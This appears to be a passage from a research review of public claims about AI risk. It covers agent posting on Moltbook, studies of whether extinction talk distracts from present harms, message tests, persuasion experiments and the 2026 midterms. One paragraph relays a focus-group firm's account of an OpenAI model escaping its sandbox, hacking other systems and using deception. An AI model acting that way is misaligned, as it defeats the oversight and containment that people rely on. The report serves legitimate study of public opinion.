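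Li looked for human influence in the timing of posts. Most agents on Moltbook ran on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. To measure how irregular an agent's posting was, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 3, 5 and 4 hours would score about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, would score above 1.

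Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. None of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. The site's 44-hour shutdown provided a partial test because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown. This was far above their usual share, as one would expect if people were attending to them.

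Timing is still an imperfect clue. A technical fault can make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and an owner can write a manifesto and have the agent post it on schedule. Li also found no link between irregular timing and other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. The 54.8% is a rough estimate of the share of agents that people prompted, and it doesn't show that people wrote the posts themselves.

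Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, offer another explanation for the existential posts that doesn't require anyone to prompt them. They studied 361,605 posts and inspected the software that assembles the text an agent reads before it writes. In the agent they examined, about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions, tools and stored information came before any post from another agent, and a typical post added only 200. The instructions included "You're becoming someone" and told the agent that it wakes up fresh each session, with files as its memory. A model trained on human writing about death and forgetting will readily continue with those themes. One agent wrote that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember".

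The agents themselves were the subject of 10.4% of the topics but 21.3% of the posts. When Dube and colleagues read roughly 210 posts that their software had classified as fearful, existential anxiety was the largest group, at 19.5%, and only 6.2% concerned a concrete technical risk. Most of this anxiety seems to be about the agent's own memory and continued existence, so a program that counted it under "existential risk" would wrongly group it with people's fear of human extinction.

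Attention makes such posts more visible. 10a Labs, a security research group, found in *When Agents Talk* (2026) that discussions of philosophy and identity drew unusually high engagement for their size. It also found two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. Yet *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents hardly adapted to one another or to feedback. A claim may keep spreading on a forum for people because it persuades them, but on Moltbook it may spread just because many agents have similar instructions or one owner has left a program running.

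Researchers can leave Moltbook out of a study of human opinion, but people may still share its AI agents' posts on other sites. Someone who shares a screenshot of an agent's manifesto may be frightened, amused or selling something, and software that reads only the words in the picture will attribute the agent's views to that person. Agents can also post on sites meant for people. If someone ran 88 agents on such a site and each warned about the end of the world, an analyst counting accounts would record 88 worried people, when there might be one or none.

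## Do the claims change what people believe or do?

In experiments, reading a few alarming headlines makes people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, and doesn't reliably make them worry less about the harm it already does. Researchers know much less about how months of such headlines affect people, or whether people who change their opinions also change their behaviour.

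### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics such as Bender and Hanna say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people already harmed by automated systems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* describes one version of this argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then lead people to neglect present harms. Both links are doubtful, because ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the worry, and companies with more money still have reason to deal with present harms that could damage their brands. However, executives could cause real distraction by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

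Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts differed in content but not in style.

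Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes ("capability"), how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
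| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing so many would produce some significant results by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of the changes stayed significant: the two increases for existential harm on the five-point scale, and the increase of 0.18 for immediate harm, where distraction would have produced a decrease.

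The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence of a distraction effect, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). But Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one of each kind, found a small increase. The 95% confidence interval for that increase, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4. Study 3 is therefore consistent with a slight distraction effect, but not with one as large as the drop in Study 2.

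Even people who had just read about extinction worried more about present harms. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, since hardly anything could have a greater impact than extinction. They may have rated the impact of extinction lower because they didn't believe it would happen.

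Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, goes further and calls the distraction claim untrue. The experiments found roughly this for individual readers in a single sitting. They can't show what happens to someone who sees extinction stories every day for a year, who might grow more worried, stop noticing them, or lose interest in the subject.

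Participants can also give every harm the highest rating, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, notes that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, the choice of experts and the attention of regulators. To find out, researchers would have to track budgets and agendas rather than readers' ratings.

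### Jobs and children beat extinction in a message test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least motivating. A message that people picked as most and least motivating equally often would score zero.

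Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. That theme ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result:

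- People avoid reminders of their own death.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic to them.
- People engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues took them from research on other subjects and acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for AI. They also point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low despite the 2023 statement on extinction and an international summit on AI safety, whereas searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 amid news of a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot.

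Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and the whole team openly wants to mobilise people. They hope that anger about nearby harms will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they admit that it might instead produce shallow measures such as parental controls. Their aim of mobilising people explains why they asked what would move people rather than what is true. It doesn't discredit the test, because campaigners have good reason to want an accurate ranking.

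The method shows only which messages people prefer to others, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. With three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can distort a theme's result. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and would have scored about zero without it. A message about AI and weapons of mass destruction may also be a version of the threat claim, so that claim's performance depends partly on how the researchers divided the themes.

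People are also poor judges of what they will do. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test may therefore lead more people to retrain than to take political action.

### Warnings work better with an example

More recent research suggests that the threat claim can persuade people if the speaker can describe a real incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that a commercial research firm held in July and August to test scripts about AI risk. The July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

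For August, Engagious replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident. By Engagious's account, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect.

This partly contradicts Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme, but it fits their explanation, because the incident made an abstract danger concrete. The comparison is loose because Engagious gives no figures for the effect, did not assign people to the scripts at random, and also changed other parts of the script. In August it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction and dropped an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber. Participants had also supported the proposed safety rules in July whether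 or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants those rules may not need the threat claim.

A longer argument can also change minds, at least among people who choose to hear it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026, then took questions from the audience and from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose among broad ranges and the median moved up by only one range.

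People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The event had no control group, some listeners may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 attendees. The audience was also very unlike the general public, since it already put the danger at 50%.

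In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic and other serious risks. After reading them, participants viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if their views had changed than if they hadn't. Their belief that AI would replace human workers barely changed, and the result for fear of losing control was inconclusive. A frightening text can make people think worse of AI without clearly persuading them of its specific claims.

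The readers also became less confident in safety testing, but some of that change may come from the wording, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after. They asked the question about society in the same form both times, so that result is more reliable.

### Forecasts of job losses and human-like language change little

The jobs theme did well in the message test, but hearing about job losses may not change people's minds. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Each of three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in a particular year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group saw no date. Together, the forecasts modestly raised worry about unemployment but made no meaningful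 difference to support for retraining or a universal basic income.

Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible than a prediction of imminent disruption. If so, the experiment might produce different results now that AI agents can complete many freelance projects.

The message test and this experiment measure different things. When people pick jobs as the most motivating theme, they may be reporting a worry they already have, which another forecast would do little to increase. A campaign might still use the jobs claim to get worried people to act, even if the claim made nobody more worried.

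Far fewer studies have tested how the claim that AI is hype affects people. The closest evidence is about the kind of language that critics blame for hype. In the main part of their study, Hou and colleagues had 718 people read explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording barely changed people's views of AI, though an effect could still build up over years of reading.

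That result doesn't show whether calling AI "autocomplete with a marketing budget" makes people trust it less, use it less or sell their shares. Engagious tested an optimistic script, and participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy. This suggests that some of the public is already sceptical, but it doesn't show that critics caused the scepticism.

### Opinions and actions can come apart

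Even a message that changes opinions may not change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot tried to win people's support for real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In one study, people became 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. But across 15 versions of the conversation, the versions that most increased support for the petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The petitions weren't about the four claims, but the result suggests that stated intentions may not reliably predict action.

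Surveys that link worry about AI with protest have a different weakness. Trippenbach and colleagues describe "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who fear for their jobs and protest much more often than the average citizen. But the researchers singled out groups that combined concern about AI with a readiness to act, so the link partly reflects that selection. The people in this group are also well educated and politically engaged, and may have been protesting about other things for years.

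The claim that AI is a threat can lead people to leave AI development or to enter it. Jacob Coxon said he left Anthropic because of the danger, and Sam Altman says Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. A few famous cases can't show which effect is more common.

Distress is harder to trace to a claim. The Reddit study of AI harms labelled about 41,000 posts as anxiety or existential distress, but frightening stories may have caused the anxiety, or people who were already anxious may have sought them out. An attacker's posts can show which claims the attacker repeated, but not whether the attack would have happened without those claims.

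### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

Two polls about the American midterm elections seem to conflict. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll, taken before the vote, in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their decision. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

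The figures differ more than a hundredfold mainly because the polls asked different questions. The Times poll let people name any issue but counted only their top one, while the NBC poll let people call several issues major. Neither figure shows how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI. The NBC figure also combines AI with data centres, so it doesn't separate fear of extinction from anger about electricity bills.

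Analysts also disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. These views differ less than they seem to, because an issue can add to a victory without being the reason for it. Hashim calls the result, by some measures, the Democrats' best since Watergate. They won by so much that many of their candidates would probably have won without the AI issue.

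The same problem affects claims about campaign money. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Gage notes that two groups critical of the industry opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Because these losses came in a landslide, they are weak evidence of the power of either side's message. Many of the industry groups' advertisements also didn't mention AI, so their candidates' defeats don't show that voters rejected what the groups say about it.

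The claims had a more visible effect on candidates. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026) argues that candidates now have to take a position on these subjects. The advertising suggests that campaigns expect these messages to work, though they may be wrong.

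Local ballot measures are the clearest evidence on voters, because people voted directly on data centres instead of on a candidate with positions on many issues. Of 41 measures, 40 went against the industry. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban on data centres into the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large operators that want tax breaks. The results show what people wanted near their homes, but not why. Someone can vote against a data centre because of its water use, noise or tax breaks without believing any of the four claims about AI.
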